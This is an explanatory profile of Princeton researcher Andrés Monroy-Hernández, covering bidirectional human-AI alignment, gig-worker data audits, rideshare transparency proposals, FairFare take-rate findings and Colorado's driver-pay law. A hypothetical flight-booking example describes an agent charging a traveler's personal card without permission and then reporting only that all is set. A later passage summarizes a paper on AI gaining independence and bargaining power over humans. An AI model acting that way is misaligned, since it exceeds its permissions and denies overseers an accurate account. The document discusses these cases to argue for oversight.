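# Andrés Monroy-Hernández on bidirectional human-AI alignment and human-centered AI

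## Who Monroy-Hernández is, and what alignment in both directions means

Andrés Monroy-Hernández is an associate professor of computer science at Princeton University. He works in human-computer interaction (HCI), the design and study of how people use computing systems, and much of his recent research is about people who drive or deliver for app companies. In 2025 he helped organize two meetings on bidirectional human-AI alignment, the idea that developers should fit AI to people and that people should get help understanding, criticizing and adapting to AI.

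Monroy-Hernández grew up in Mexico in what Princeton Alumni Weekly describes as an activist family. His parents belonged to an organization that tried to help workers at newly arrived U.S. car factories form unions. He entered college to study physics, switched to computing, and finished a doctorate at MIT in 2012. At MIT he worked on Scratch, an online community where children learn to program. He then spent about a decade in industry. According to his Princeton University faculty profile, *Andrés Monroy-Hernández*, he was first on the leadership team of FUSE Labs, a group within Microsoft Research, and then founded and managed the human-computer interaction research team at Snap, the company behind Snapchat.

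He told Aldoubosh and Kim (2022), on the student podcast *Brains, Black Holes, and Beyond*, that he moved to Princeton because throughout his years at Microsoft and Snap there had been projects he thought important for society but unconnected to a company's profits. At Princeton he co-leads the HCI Lab and is associated faculty at the Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). The center's labor program, *Dialogues in AI and Work*, works with his group to bring labor advocates, technologists, cities and policymakers into conversation. His lab's projects include the Workers' Algorithm Observatory, a set of tools for worker-led audits, and OpenCourier, a protocol for locally owned food delivery.

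### Gig work, and the question of whom AI should serve

A gig worker takes short paid jobs, such as rides or deliveries, through an app. The platform is the company whose app assigns and prices those jobs, such as Uber or Lyft. Researchers call it algorithmic management when software does a manager's work by handing out jobs, setting pay and closing accounts. "Your boss is the algorithm," Monroy-Hernández told Tomlinson (2025) in *Students Partner on Tech Projects Designed to Help Workers*.

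When a platform deactivates a worker, it closes their account, which ends the work. Deactivation can be hard to contest. In spring 2025, a group of students in Monroy-Hernández's course on the future of work helped Drivers Union, in Washington state, make sense of data from legal cases in which drivers believed platforms had deactivated them unfairly. The union's lawyers wanted a better idea of which challenges could succeed.

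AI alignment means making AI systems do what people intend or value. In practice, most of this work has happened before a model is released. Developers collect human judgments, for example by asking people which of two answers they prefer, and train the model toward the preferred answers.

Deciding which people count is harder than that description suggests. In the HCI literature, Michael Terry and colleagues define an aligned AI as one that produces the outcomes intended by "its creator and/or user" without bad side effects for anyone else. A ride-hailing app's pricing software may do everything its creator intended. But the driver did not create it and is a user only in a limited sense, so this definition accounts for a driver's interests mainly through its condition about side effects.

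### The framework

In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, posted in June 2024, Shen, Knearem and colleagues tried to broaden the view of alignment. In *Position* (2025), a later version for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, they urged researchers to say explicitly what they mean by "alignment". Monroy-Hernández is not an author of either version.

The 2024 paper is a literature review that also makes a proposal. The review started with 34,213 publications from January 2019 to January 2024, in HCI, machine learning and language processing, and narrowed them to 411, which thirteen researchers coded by hand. Its authors mainly object that the literature treats alignment as a static, one-way process of getting people's goals into the machine. They think this misses what happens after release, when people change how they write, decide and work because of the AI, and then want different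 things from it.

They also had to decide what AI should align with. They chose values over instructions, which are hard to write completely, and over preferences, because people sometimes prefer things that harm them. They use the plural because different groups hold different values. Their catalogue has 69 examples, including two that none of the 411 papers studied, loyalty and protection of the environment.

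The framework combines two processes. Aligning AI to humans means using what people specify to train, steer and customize AI. Aligning humans to AI means studying how people's thinking and behavior adapt to AI, and helping people understand, critique, collaborate with and adapt to it. "Humans" here includes people who never use an AI system but may be affected by it.

Aligning AI to humans raises two research questions. The first is which values matter and how people express them. People can write down principles, rank answers or talk to the system, and developers can also infer values from the options people discard. The second is how developers build those values in, whether through training data, the learning process or prompts at the time of use, and how anyone checks the result. Shen and colleagues found much less research on evaluation that involves people than on automatic evaluation.

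On the human side, they ask how people might learn to perceive, explain and critique AI. This includes courses and explanations, as well as audits of systems already in use. They also ask how people and societies change their behavior in response to AI, which covers teamwork with AI, effects on jobs and schools, and regulation.

The framework treats audits as part of aligning humans to AI, so a project like Monroy-Hernández's Workers' Algorithm Observatory fits within it. This is an inference from the descriptions of the framework and the project, not a claim he has made.

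### One flight, seen from both sides

The review's corpus ends in January 2024, so it includes little of the later work on AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. Long and Chilton (2026), in *SPEAR*, extend the idea of two-way alignment to agents.

A traveler at Columbia University in New York asks a booking agent for an "affordable and convenient" flight to a conference near Washington. To align the AI to this traveler, someone has to define those words. The agent might propose a flight from LaGuardia for under $400, leaving between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. The traveler answers that JFK, which is farther away, is fine if it saves at least $100. Whether the agent should save that trade-off as a default is a design decision. If it does, it may keep sending the traveler to JFK long after the traveler has started to care more about a short trip to the airport than about saving money.

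When the agent goes to pay, the company account has expired, so it charges the traveler's personal card, which the booking page had saved. It then reports only that the flight is booked and all is set. The agent booked the right flight, but it treated permission to book as permission to choose who pays.

On the human side, the traveler may come to trust the agent to match their preferences after several good trips, and read only the summary instead of the full itinerary. This is the wrong kind of adaptation because, in this booking, the summary left out the change of card. Learning that the agent may switch payment methods, or that it doesn't retain preferences between trips, would be a useful adaptation. The employer might also need a rule about which accounts an agent may charge, since the human side includes changes in how organizations behave.

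Aligning humans to AI means helping people learn what a system can do and where it fails, and challenge it when it does fail. It does not mean getting them to obey the system, adopt its goals or trust it more. Shen and colleagues want to encourage critical thinking instead of blind reliance, and they count a decision to reject an AI tool as part of this work. Long and Chilton go further and say that human adaptation is not alignment in itself. They aim for reliance that matches what the system can do and that people can revise.

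The name is still easy to read the opposite way, and the wording has not always helped. The abstract of the NeurIPS version describes the human half as supporting "cognitive, behavioral, and societal adaptation" to fast-moving technology, a phrase that no longer mentions critique.

Some researchers do mean something closer to mutual adjustment. *Co-Alignment*, a 2025 paper, describes a method in which human and AI both adapt as they collaborate, with a mathematical cap on the AI's influence. It reports a 46% improvement in synergy between the partners, but the "humans" in the experiment were simulated, so the result is weak evidence about real people. The paper also acknowledges that an AI that actively shapes human behavior raises ethical questions that a technical cap cannot settle.

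### The 2025 meetings and his part in them

Both meetings took place around the end of April 2025. One was a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference in Singapore. The other was a special interest group session, essentially an organized discussion, at CHI, a leading HCI conference.

*Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, a workshop page by Shen, Ma and colleagues (2025), lists 15 organizers and has a technical slant. The organizers wanted machine-learning methods that let AI systems keep adjusting to people after training, and ways to evaluate those adjustments as they happen. They also put the effects on different populations on the agenda.

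The keynote speakers were Been Kim, Frauke Kreuter, Hung-yi Lee, Brad Myers, Dan Bohus, Pavel Izmailov and Richard Ngo. They were an unusual mix for an alignment event. Kreuter is a survey statistician, Myers directs Carnegie Mellon's HCI institute, and Izmailov was then at Anthropic and had earlier worked on OpenAI's superalignment team. Kreuter, Izmailov and Ngo also sat on the expert panel with Tammy Masterson.

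The CHI paper, also titled *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, has 11 authors. In it, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) aim to outline the emerging research areas, propose a blueprint of goals and challenges, and set up a shared platform for people from HCI, AI and the social sciences.

Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2026), who organized the follow-up workshop, report in *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* that the ICLR workshop received more than 100 submissions and that the CHI session filled its room with over 100 participants. They had reason to stress the interest because they were making the case for another meeting, but the numbers seem plausible. The follow-up was a three-hour workshop planned for CHI 2026 in Barcelona, with keynotes by Lama Ahmad of OpenAI and the HCI researcher Elizabeth Churchill. It kept the broad aim of 2025 and added group exercises, including one in which teams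 would draft short position papers during the workshop.

Monroy-Hernández co-organized both 2025 meetings and co-wrote the CHI paper. He is not listed among the workshop's keynote speakers or panelists, or among the four people who gave the opening and closing remarks. He is also not an organizer of the 2026 workshop, but only four of the 11 people who wrote the 2025 CHI paper are, so his absence doesn't suggest a falling-out.

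The only evidence of his views on alignment is in these joint texts. When he speaks for himself, he discusses related subjects. In December 2022, a year and a half before the framework appeared, Aldoubosh and Kim asked him how scientists were dealing with bias in AI. He said it was "not an area that I actively work on" and pointed to his colleague Olga Russakovsky.

But he also offered a general view of how to correct harmful technology, which he credited to a Harvard professor. The four levers are code, law, culture and markets, and none is enough alone. He also hoped more people would come to see technology as something they can build for their own benefit, rather than something to "passively accept". These remarks are consistent with the critical half of "aligning humans to AI", but he did not endorse it in them or discuss AI systems that escape human control.

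### Two objections

Alignment in both directions raises the question of who has to adapt. Drivers did not choose the software that prices their rides, and those who need the income cannot easily stop using it. Telling them to "learn to work with AI" could become an easy substitute for changing the AI.

Some evidence suggests that governments lean this way. In the *Global Index on Responsible AI*, Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) assessed 135 countries and found activity on AI literacy in 106, but frameworks for labor protection in only 39. This comparison slightly overstates the gap, because "activity" is a looser test than a framework. The gap is still wide when only frameworks are counted, with 71 countries having one for AI literacy and 39 for labor protection. In a foreword to the index, the philanthropist Vilas Dhar admits that his own field keeps backing curricula and literacy campaigns,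 work that is "measurable, fundable, and less contested".

Defenders of the framework can reasonably reply that Shen and colleagues put audits and regulation on the human side, along with training courses, and include people who never chose the system. A union that investigates a pricing algorithm is aligning humans to AI in their sense.

This refutes the charge that the framework demands compliance, but it leaves open who does the work of noticing and correcting misalignment. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), which draws on the framework, takes up that question from related research. For a driver, this is most of the problem, because the hours spent documenting an unexplained deactivation are unpaid. The framework needs a rule for dividing that work between the people who run a system and the people who live under it, and its definition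 does not include one.

People who worry about much more capable AI have a different complaint, which is that understanding a model, however well, does not stop it from acting against its instructions. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) formalizes this worry. It assumes that as an AI becomes more capable, it also becomes more independent of people, has less to lose from a conflict with them and gains bargaining power, while conflict becomes more damaging for humans. Under those assumptions, a mutually beneficial relationship lasts only as long as the AI stays sufficiently aligned. The paper recommends using the period of cooperation to build tools to verify alignment, secure commitments from AI while humans can still halt the transition, and preserve the ability to penalize it. The conclusion depends on the assumptions, especially the link from capability to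 independence, though none of them looks far-fetched.

Human adaptation is meant to supplement the work of aligning AI to humans, which remains half of the framework. Shen and colleagues also give people an active part in safety, and want them to be able to spot risky intentions in deployed systems and block the behavior that follows.

That is reasonable but incomplete, because the same paper notes that checking every step becomes slow or infeasible for people as tasks get harder. The traveler in the booking example was able to object to the wrong card but never got the chance, because the agent left it out of its report. When a system hides what it is doing, people need records it cannot edit, monitoring by someone other than the user, and a way to shut it off. Well-informed users can make good use of those controls, but developers have to build them.

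## What rideshare drivers need to know, and the case for public reporting

An Uber driver who suspects unfair pay has very little to compare it with, because only the company sees all the trips. According to Princeton University's *New tool drives gig workers toward wage transparency*, drivers can get their own payment history, but platforms make this difficult and offer no way to combine records at scale.

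The Workers' Algorithm Observatory tries to give workers something to compare. It launched in 2022 and received money from the Mozilla Technology Fund as part of the fund's 2023 "Auditing AI" cohort. Mozilla Foundation's *Gigbox* traces it to two researchers, Dana Calacci and Danny Spitzberg, who build tools that gig workers can use to investigate their own conditions. The team also includes Monroy-Hernández; Samantha Dalal, who studies workplace technology; and Varun Nagaraj Rao, a doctoral student at Princeton.

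The Observatory runs crowdsourced audits, in which many people subject to a closed system pool their data to test it from outside. If enough drivers share their records, researchers who can't read the code that sets pay can still compare pay across trips of similar length, time and place. This may reveal a difference without explaining it, since the platform can use information that drivers don't see. The results also depend on which drivers volunteer.

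Its first app, Gigbox, lets workers on Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other platforms pool data in this way. Dalal told Mozilla that earlier research had often sidelined workers and produced results of little use to them, so the team began by asking workers what they wanted to know.

### What drivers say is missing

In *Rideshare Transparency*, Rao, Dalal and colleagues (2024), including Monroy-Hernández, put that question to nine Uber and Lyft drivers in the northeastern United States. In interviews of about 90 minutes, each driver marked up ten printed screenshots, circling whatever they felt uncertain about and writing in what they would have liked to know.

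This method keeps complaints concrete because drivers react to an app they use. It also encourages them to find something missing. The researchers even told drivers, in the interview script, that their goal was to "advocate for greater transparency of these algorithms". The interviews are good evidence of what confuses drivers and weaker evidence of how much that confusion matters to them compared with, say, low pay.

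In some regions, the app shows drivers the expected pay for a trip in advance. In others, it shows the time and distance, and drivers have a few seconds to work out the pay from rates per mile and per minute. The expected pay can also be misleading. One driver made $13 on a trip that included an hour in traffic.

Promotions confused drivers even more. Surge pricing raises pay where demand is high. The app shows it as a map in shades of red, but drivers couldn't tell where the zones began. One expected a $19 surge to fall to about $8 by the time they got there. Another complained about "quests", which reward drivers for completing a set number of rides. This driver said an offer of $200 for 40 rides paid nothing to anyone who had already earned $200 on those rides. The study's background section describes a quest as extra pay, so the driver may have seen a different kind of offer or misread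 this one.

Drivers typically have less than ten seconds to accept a ride, often while driving, and those in lower reward tiers see less information about the destination. Drivers asked for town names or landmarks, and for a pause button that would hold offers until they had stopped.

The drivers also didn't know how the app assigns jobs. Many believed that turning down or canceling rides would bring them worse offers, but they had no way to check. One woman was wary of some neighborhoods late at night but would not cancel a trip there for fear of damaging her rating. Without this information, she accepts a risk to protect a rating that may not matter.

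The most concrete evidence of unequal pay came from a driver in New Jersey. Uber's rates were $1.23 a mile and $0.21 a minute for pickups east of the Garden State Parkway, but $0.70 and $0.18 for pickups west of it, though the pickup points might be less than a mile apart. Rao and colleagues call this algorithmic wage discrimination, meaning different pay for similar work, but the rates are evidence only of a price difference between zones. Another driver suspected that Uber offers two people different amounts for the same trip, but the screenshots aren't enough to tell whether it does.

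### Counting complaints with a language model

Nine drivers can't show how common a complaint is. To get at that, the group turned to two Reddit forums, r/uberdrivers and r/lyftdrivers, and to a method that Rao, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *QuaLLM*, describe in more detail. They collected posts from 2019 to 2022 and removed the shortest tenth, which left 65,377 posts and 1,392,776 comments. They then split these into 13,077 batches of about five posts each, with their comments, and gave a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, four tasks:

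1. List the concerns about the platforms' algorithms in each batch, merge similar ones, and attach a quote to each. This produced 58,728 concerns.
2. Sort each concern under transparency, predictability, safety, fairness or "other". Transparency received 24,721, or 42%.
3. Name the five most frequent complaints within each of the four themes.
4. Assign every concern in a theme to one of its five complaints or to "other", so that the researchers can count them.

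The researchers then selected the 31,340 concerns they considered relevant to transparency and regrouped them under the four topics from the interviews.

| Topic | Concerns | Most common complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Promotions | 11,490 | Understanding and qualifying for bonuses and quests (6,679) |
| Fares | 9,083 | Opaque fare calculation (7,202) |
| Job assignment | 7,221 | How algorithms assign rides and determine earnings (2,765) |
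| Routes | 3,546 | Poor pay for long pickups and waits (1,429) |

The model cost $1,662.30 to run. The largest earlier study of this kind that the group found covered about 2,600 posts, which its author coded by hand.

A "concern" is a summary that the model wrote after merging similar complaints within a batch. One concern may represent a single comment or dozens, so the 7,202 concerns about fare calculation are not a count of drivers. The first prompt also told the model to look for complaints about a lack of information, so transparency unsurprisingly ranked first, and the 42% can't show that drivers care more about information than about pay. Some of the concerns in the table are hardly about information at all. For example, the top complaint about routes is really about pay, and the next is about glitchy navigation.

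To check the first step, two researchers read 125 posts and their 2,511 comments and made their own list of concerns. The model had found 78% of the concerns on their list, but only 55% of the concerns it produced matched any on the list. Rao and colleagues explain that most of the extra concerns did appear in the posts but had nothing to do with algorithms, and that the sorting step moved most of them into "other".

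The counts don't support that last claim. If the sample was typical, about 26,000 of the 58,728 concerns had no match, but only 10,855 were put in "other". The researchers later dropped another 16,533, so the final counts may be more accurate, but they don't report repeating the check afterward.

The model did better at sorting. On samples of 100 concerns, it matched human labels 74% of the time in the second step and 82% in the fourth. In a separate test of the second step, three people agreed with one another at 0.59, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model agreed with their majority view almost as well, at 0.54. The people didn't agree very closely themselves, probably because the categories overlap.

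A newer model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but it would not change who posts on Reddit. The researchers acknowledge that forum users may be more likely than drivers in general to be male, comfortable with technology and opinionated, and that English-language forums can exclude immigrant drivers. The model also failed on 11% of the input, partly because of problems with content such as profanity, so the angriest posts may be missing. The posts show that the nine drivers' complaints are widespread among forum users, but they can't be used to estimate the share of all drivers who have them.

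The group's later work has the same limits. In *PolicyPulse*, Colby, Rao and colleagues (2025) built a tool that lets policy researchers explore Reddit discussions without writing code. Its output covered 11 of 15 themes in a report on climate change and 16 of 19 in one on parenting and screens. Eleven policy researchers tried it, and most found it fast, but they rated its data quality lowest. They wanted to know who was speaking and to see the original posts.

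Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that trial again in *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* and add a much larger test on how Americans see AI's effect on the economy. They ran the method on about 5.5 million Reddit entries and on 1,058 interviews conducted by a chatbot. Each source yielded 16 of the 22 themes the researchers had found in six published reports. That is decent coverage for a first look, though the comparison measures only what the method misses, not what it gets wrong.

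The government's role made up 26% of the interview quotes but 1% of the Reddit quotes. The chatbot had asked drivers about it, while Reddit users were free not to mention it. A topic's share of forum talk is therefore a poor guide to what people would say if asked. Liu and colleagues recommend the method as a supplement to surveys and interviews, which seems right.

### The argument for mandatory reports

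In June 2024 the group turned its findings into a policy memo, *Call for Transparency in Rideshare Platform Operations*. In it, Rao, Dalal and colleagues (2024), including Monroy-Hernández, argue that missing information harms drivers, that platforms won't volunteer it, and that the law should therefore require regular public transparency reports.

The interviews partly support the claim of harm. Drivers waste time chasing surges and take rides they consider unsafe to protect their ratings. But some of the harms have little to do with information. One driver who picked up passengers in a dangerous area at 3 a.m. knew the risk but said, "You don't have a choice; otherwise you will make no money." The memo calls the lack of transparency "a core cause of platform harm", but nine interviews and two forums are not enough evidence to establish that.

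The claim that platforms won't act on their own rests mostly on incentives. A company that knows more than both its drivers and its riders can profit from that advantage, so it has little reason to share what it knows. This is plausible, but companies sometimes disclose information under pressure, as Facebook did when it opened a public library of the ads it runs. The case for public reporting depends only on the weaker claim that a company left to itself will choose what to reveal and leave out what could hurt it.

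Even if both premises hold, they don't establish the need for *public* reports, because a law could instead require platforms to show drivers more in the app. The group responds that drivers have seconds to decide, often while driving, and more numbers on the screen would distract them, so they need records they can study afterward. That only justifies giving the records to drivers. The case for publishing them is that researchers, journalists and regulators could then check the whole system, including for unequal pay that no single driver could detect.

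The memo lists 51 items for platforms to publish. Twenty-four concern individual rides, such as what the rider paid, what the driver received and what the platform kept. Eleven are statistics about drivers in each area, including average hourly earnings. Nine cover the algorithms, including the data they use and how major changes affect drivers. The remaining seven cover company policies and their results, including the number and outcomes of deactivations and appeals.

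The group wants monthly releases covering every trip in a given area, in formats that people can download and search. It also wants legal protection for workers and researchers who use the data, because many of the drivers it interviewed feared reprisals. Chicago and New York City already publish trip data, and Colorado adopted some disclosure rules in a 2024 law that the group helped shape, according to *Building on Colorado's Success* from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy.

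### Objections

The memo gives the companies' objections only in the researchers' summary, which may not present them fairly. On trade secrets, Rao and colleagues reply that a platform can disclose an algorithm's inputs and outputs without revealing its code. They also cite a California case in which Uber's secrecy claims were described as "seriously misleading". Their reply works well for fares and pay, but less well for the architecture of the platforms' AI models, which is also on the memo's list of requested disclosures. The researchers could drop that request with little loss to drivers.

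On privacy, the memo cites Chicago, which removes identifying details and groups data before publishing it. But the proposed reports would include up to eight kinds of timestamp and two zip codes for each ride, so someone who knows when a neighbor left home might identify the trip. Regulators can make the times and places less precise, but that makes similar rides harder to compare, and the memo doesn't specify how much precision to keep.

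Platforms also object to the cost. Chicago officials told the group that their program costs roughly $65,000 a year, plus $35,000 to set up. That is cheap, but it covers only the city's hosting and staff, and a company would have its own costs in preparing the data.

Rao and colleagues discuss gaming in the longer study, but the memo doesn't address it. If everyone can see where surges are, drivers may crowd into those areas and leave too few elsewhere. Monthly releases would largely avoid this because the surge data would be out of date, but the list also includes "ongoing" surges and quests. A harder problem is that public pricing data could lead platforms to converge on similar prices, leaving riders with less choice. The researchers leave policymakers to weigh that risk.

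The last objection is that disclosure may change nothing. Companies can publish large amounts of data that looks open but answers no important question, a practice critics call "transparency washing". Rao and colleagues accept this but reply that Facebook's ad library led to research, lawsuits and eventually changes to how the company targets job and housing ads. In Chicago, researchers used the city's data to find signs of biased pricing across neighborhoods. According to the memo, platforms dismissed such findings for leaving out factors such as trip purpose and time of day. The group takes this as a reason to demand fuller data. The platforms' response also shows that data alone doesn't persuade a company that can always point to a missing factor.

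Public reporting only helps if someone with enough power to act on the data uses it. One driver told the researchers that with fair pay, "a lot of these issues wouldn't be a thing." A report can help a union or a city argue for higher pay, but it can't raise pay by itself. The study also suggests that, alongside public reporting, workers build their own data collectives, since they can do so without waiting for a legislature.

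## FairFare and FareShare: tools that turn drivers' records into evidence

In June 2023, Monroy-Hernández's group and the union Colorado Independent Drivers United began building a drivers' data collective. The union wanted to use the data to persuade legislators. It had backed a rideshare transparency bill earlier that year, and the bill failed. Some organizers thought lawmakers had trusted the companies' lobbyists more because the lobbyists could cite internal data, while the union had mostly anecdotes and screenshots.

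*FairFare* (Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes how the union and the researchers chose what to measure. Members first wanted to investigate misleading bonuses and quests, but drivers would have had to take screenshots of these short-lived offers, sometimes while driving. In late July an organizer suggested measuring the take rate instead, which is the share of the rider's price, excluding tips, that the platform keeps. Some passengers had been getting into the car angry about the price, and drivers had tried to calm them down by showing them the driver's pay.

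The researchers proposed putting a flyer with a QR code in each car. Passengers would scan it and enter what they paid, drivers would enter their pay, and software would match the two by car and time. Drivers rejected this because a passenger might complain about the request, or Uber might treat the flyer as banned advertising, and either could get a driver deactivated.

The team then found Argyle, a company that retrieves pay records from workers' accounts. For Uber, those records include what the rider paid. One of the researchers drives for Uber part-time, so the team could order rides from that researcher and check that the records matched what the driver and rider saw in the app. Lyft's records lacked the rider's price, so the take-rate study covers only Uber.

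### From a driver's account to a database

A driver opens FairFare in a web browser, optionally names a union or other group, and agrees to share data with the researchers. The driver then logs in to Uber through Argyle, which retrieves the account's entire history and checks for new rides every day. Once the data arrives, FairFare texts the driver a link to a three-question survey. After answering, the driver sees their average, highest and lowest take rates.

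FairFare keeps names, contact details and account numbers in a separate table with restricted access. Drivers can see only their own rides, and only the research team can see everyone's. The union gets summary reports as slides. Drivers can also have their data deleted, which the team first did by hand and later automated.

The main danger is that Uber could still find out who took part despite these protections. The times and places of trips can identify a driver even without a name, and a company could seek the records through a subpoena. Drivers must also trust Argyle not to resell access to their data. Its terms limit sharing to partners the driver has approved, but a driver has no practical way to check that it complies. The researchers plan to replace Argyle with their own software. Drivers would then no longer have to trust Argyle, but the records could still be subpoenaed.

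### Calculating the take rate

FairFare uses this formula for each ride:

**Take rate = platform fees / (rider price − tips) × 100**

Suppose a rider pays $25, including a $3 tip, and Uber's fee is $7.70. The price without the tip is $22, so the take rate is 7.70 / 22, or 35%.

The formula ignores bonuses. If Uber also paid the driver a $2 bonus for this ride, it would keep $5.70, or about 26%, but FairFare would still record 35%. The researchers also drop rides with negative take rates, which can happen when Uber discounts a fare so heavily that it loses money. Three rides at 35%, 35% and −10% average 20%, but without the last one they average 35%.

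Both choices make Uber's average cut look larger than it was. Calacci and colleagues don't say how many rides they dropped, so it's hard to know how much this matters. Uber also has to pay for things like insurance out of the fee, so the fee isn't profit.

### What the rides showed

The union recruited 45 drivers by email, on WhatsApp and in person at the airport. Because Argyle retrieves a driver's whole history, their 76,625 rides go back to January 2017. On average, the rider paid $24.71, the driver received $13.60 in base pay and $2.82 in tips, and Uber charged $7.44 in fees. The average take rate was 30%. Princeton University reports the same counts and average for the journal version, published in October 2025, and adds that a few rides had take rates as low as 10% or as high as 80%.

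Putting those average dollar amounts into the formula gives 34%, not 30%. Both are correct, but the 30% is calculated with every ride weighted equally, while the 34% is Uber's share of all the money riders paid, excluding tips. The 34% is higher because Uber tended to keep a larger share of the fare on expensive rides.

The take rate peaked near 44% around 2021–2022 and fell to about 24% in 2024. During these years, Uber moved from fixed rates per mile and minute to "upfront pricing", in which an algorithm sets the pay for each trip. The researchers believe upfront pricing reached many U.S. markets in early 2022, but Uber doesn't publish the dates by region, so they couldn't test whether it caused the rise or the fall. The data cover only 45 drivers, so a change in who was driving could also have affected the take rate.

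In the survey, drivers guessed that Uber took 55% on average and said 21% would be fair. Their actual rate was 33%, less than they guessed but more than they considered fair. (The 33% figure is higher than 30% probably because it averages over drivers instead of rides.)

### Surge and airport rides

Calacci and colleagues also report that Uber takes a larger share of the fare on surge and airport rides, which drivers generally want. They base this claim on the mode, or most common take rate. The result is different for the average take rate and for Uber's share of total fares, which can be calculated from the averages they publish.

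| Type of ride | Most common take rate | Average take rate | Uber's share of total fares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge | 38.87% | 30.55% | 38% |
| Non-surge | 27.24% | 29.92% | 33% |
| Airport | 28.52% | 28.99% | 34% |
| Non-airport | 27.24% | 30.14% | 34% |

The data don't support the airport claim. The average take rate is lower on airport rides, and Uber's share of the money is about the same. The researchers call the difference statistically significant, but with this many rides even a trivial difference can be.

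The surge claim is better supported than the average suggests. Uber's take rate on a typical surge ride was almost the same as on other rides, but its share of total surge fares was about five percentage points higher than its share of other fares. Reporting this difference would have been clearer than reporting the mode, which can change a lot with small changes in the data or rounding.

More Perfect Union, a progressive news outlet, reported that Uber was taking "as much as 53%". This figure came from preliminary FairFare data, in which the most common rate was 53% for surge rides and 46% for other rides. Both figures are modes rather than averages, and in the later dataset they are 39% and 27%. Uber did take more than half of some fares, but the study doesn't support the idea that it usually does.

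### A larger study in Britain

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) used better data, which drivers obtained through their legal right in Britain to request their records from Uber. In total, 258 drivers contributed more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024. Uber charged a fixed 25% commission until 2023, when it introduced dynamic pricing, which lets the rider's price and the driver's pay vary independently.

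Afterward, Uber's average cut stayed at 25%, as the company had claimed. But the median rose to 29%, and on some trips Uber kept more than half. The average held steady partly because Uber lost money on other trips. Binns and colleagues included those trips in their data and FairFare excludes them, so comparing 25% with 30% doesn't show that Uber takes more in Colorado.

They also found that Uber takes a larger share of higher fares, which fits the gap between 30% and 34% in Colorado. This helps explain how the revenue Uber kept after paying drivers rose 38% per hour on the road, from £8.47 to £11.70, while its average take rate didn't change. A steady average take rate is therefore poor evidence that drivers' position hasn't changed.

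Drivers can learn more from their hourly pay than from the take rate. Average hourly pay, counting time spent waiting for a job, fell from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after, adjusted for inflation but before costs such as fuel. Among 114 drivers who worked throughout, 93 earned less per hour. Binns and colleagues can't show that dynamic pricing caused this, because demand and the number of drivers changed too. They also lack take rates for the year just before the switch, because Uber's records had stopped showing the passenger's fare.

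Drivers in both countries signed up through organizations that campaign on their behalf, so those with grievances may be overrepresented, even in a large dataset. By December 2025, FairFare had collected data on four million rides from over a thousand accounts, but it still depended on continued access to Uber's records. The project may also have stopped. Civic Tech Field Guide's *FairFare* (2025), a directory entry last modified in July 2026, lists it as "put to rest" without giving a reason.

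### Did the data change Colorado's law?

The union tried again in 2024, and Colorado's governor signed Senate Bill 24-75 on June 5. That summer, the researchers interviewed two of the union's officers for 45 minutes. The officers said the research had given them "a clearer picture of what to debate" in the bill's language and had helped them argue for transparency. They particularly valued examples of rides on which Uber took 80% or more.

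The organizers probably did negotiate with more confidence, since they had the first report in October 2023, before the legislative session began. But they had reason to be generous in judging the research, because they wanted to keep working with the researchers, one of whom was a part-time organizer for the union. Calacci and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias, and they didn't interview legislators or lobbyists, who would know more about what changed the bill.

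The preprint is also inconsistent on this point. In the conclusion, the researchers write that the data "directly influenced language" in the law, but in the discussion they concede that they can't trace any specific phrase to the data. In the abstract of the journal version, *FairFare* (Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2026), they claim only that organizers reported it "helped influence state-level advocacy", which is the claim the evidence supports.

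The 30% average did little to help the campaign because it was lower than drivers had believed. The organizers wanted extreme cases, and the researchers found that the organizers looked for other data when the numbers didn't support their arguments. Choosing the worst rides would be a bad way to argue for a cap on Uber's cut, but it's a more reasonable way to argue for disclosure on every ride, since a driver who might lose anywhere from 10% to 80% of a fare can't learn much from an average.

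### What the law requires, and what followed

The law doesn't cap the take rate, set minimum pay or even use the term "take rate". Colorado Division of Labor Standards and Statistics' *Interpretive Notice & Formal Opinion (“INFO”) #23B* (2025) explains what companies must do:

- Before a driver accepts a ride, show the pay, the estimated time and distance, and how far away the rider is.
- After the ride, show the driver what the rider paid and what the driver received. Riders must see both amounts before the app asks for a tip.
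- At least monthly, send drivers a summary of their pay, hours and miles, including time spent waiting.
- Publish a deactivation policy, tell deactivated drivers which rule they broke, and give them 30 days to challenge the decision.

If a driver wins a challenge, the company must restore the account within 24 hours. But the right to challenge is limited. In one of the Division's examples, a company deactivates a driver whose rating has fallen below its minimum, and the driver objects that the reviews were unfair. The company may uphold the deactivation without considering whether the reviews were fair, because its policy depends only on the rating.

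Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-075* (2024), the payment disclosures began in February 2025 and the deactivation rules followed in June. Uber sued, arguing that the disclosures violated its right to free speech. In *The Untapped Potential of Rideshare Take Rate Disclosure Requirements*, Rostain reports that a federal judge refused to block the law before enforcement but suggested that its detailed rules on timing and presentation might be a substantial burden.

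Uber also stopped letting riders tip in the app during a ride. It told drivers the law was the reason, although the law only requires the app to show the fare first. It ended a feature that let drivers choose where they worked if they accepted enough rides. Many drivers saw this as retaliation. The law forbids companies to limit area preferences because a driver turns down rides, so Uber couldn't have kept the feature as it was, but it could have offered it to all drivers.

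Uber and the state settled in November 2025 without disclosing the terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Settles Challenge to Colorado Driver Pay Disclosure Law* (2025). Three days after Uber moved to drop the case, the Division updated its notice. The updated notice says riders may tip before or during a ride, as long as they have seen the expected amounts. The timing suggests a connection, but neither side has publicly confirmed one.

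Since August 2026, companies have also had to report to the state twice a year on deactivations, challenges, a sample of rides, and each driver's hours, miles and pay. Anyone can request these records, with drivers' identities removed. They partly provide the public transparency reporting that Monroy-Hernández's group had proposed. They could also show whether pay improves, the kind of before-and-after comparison the union's officers had asked for.

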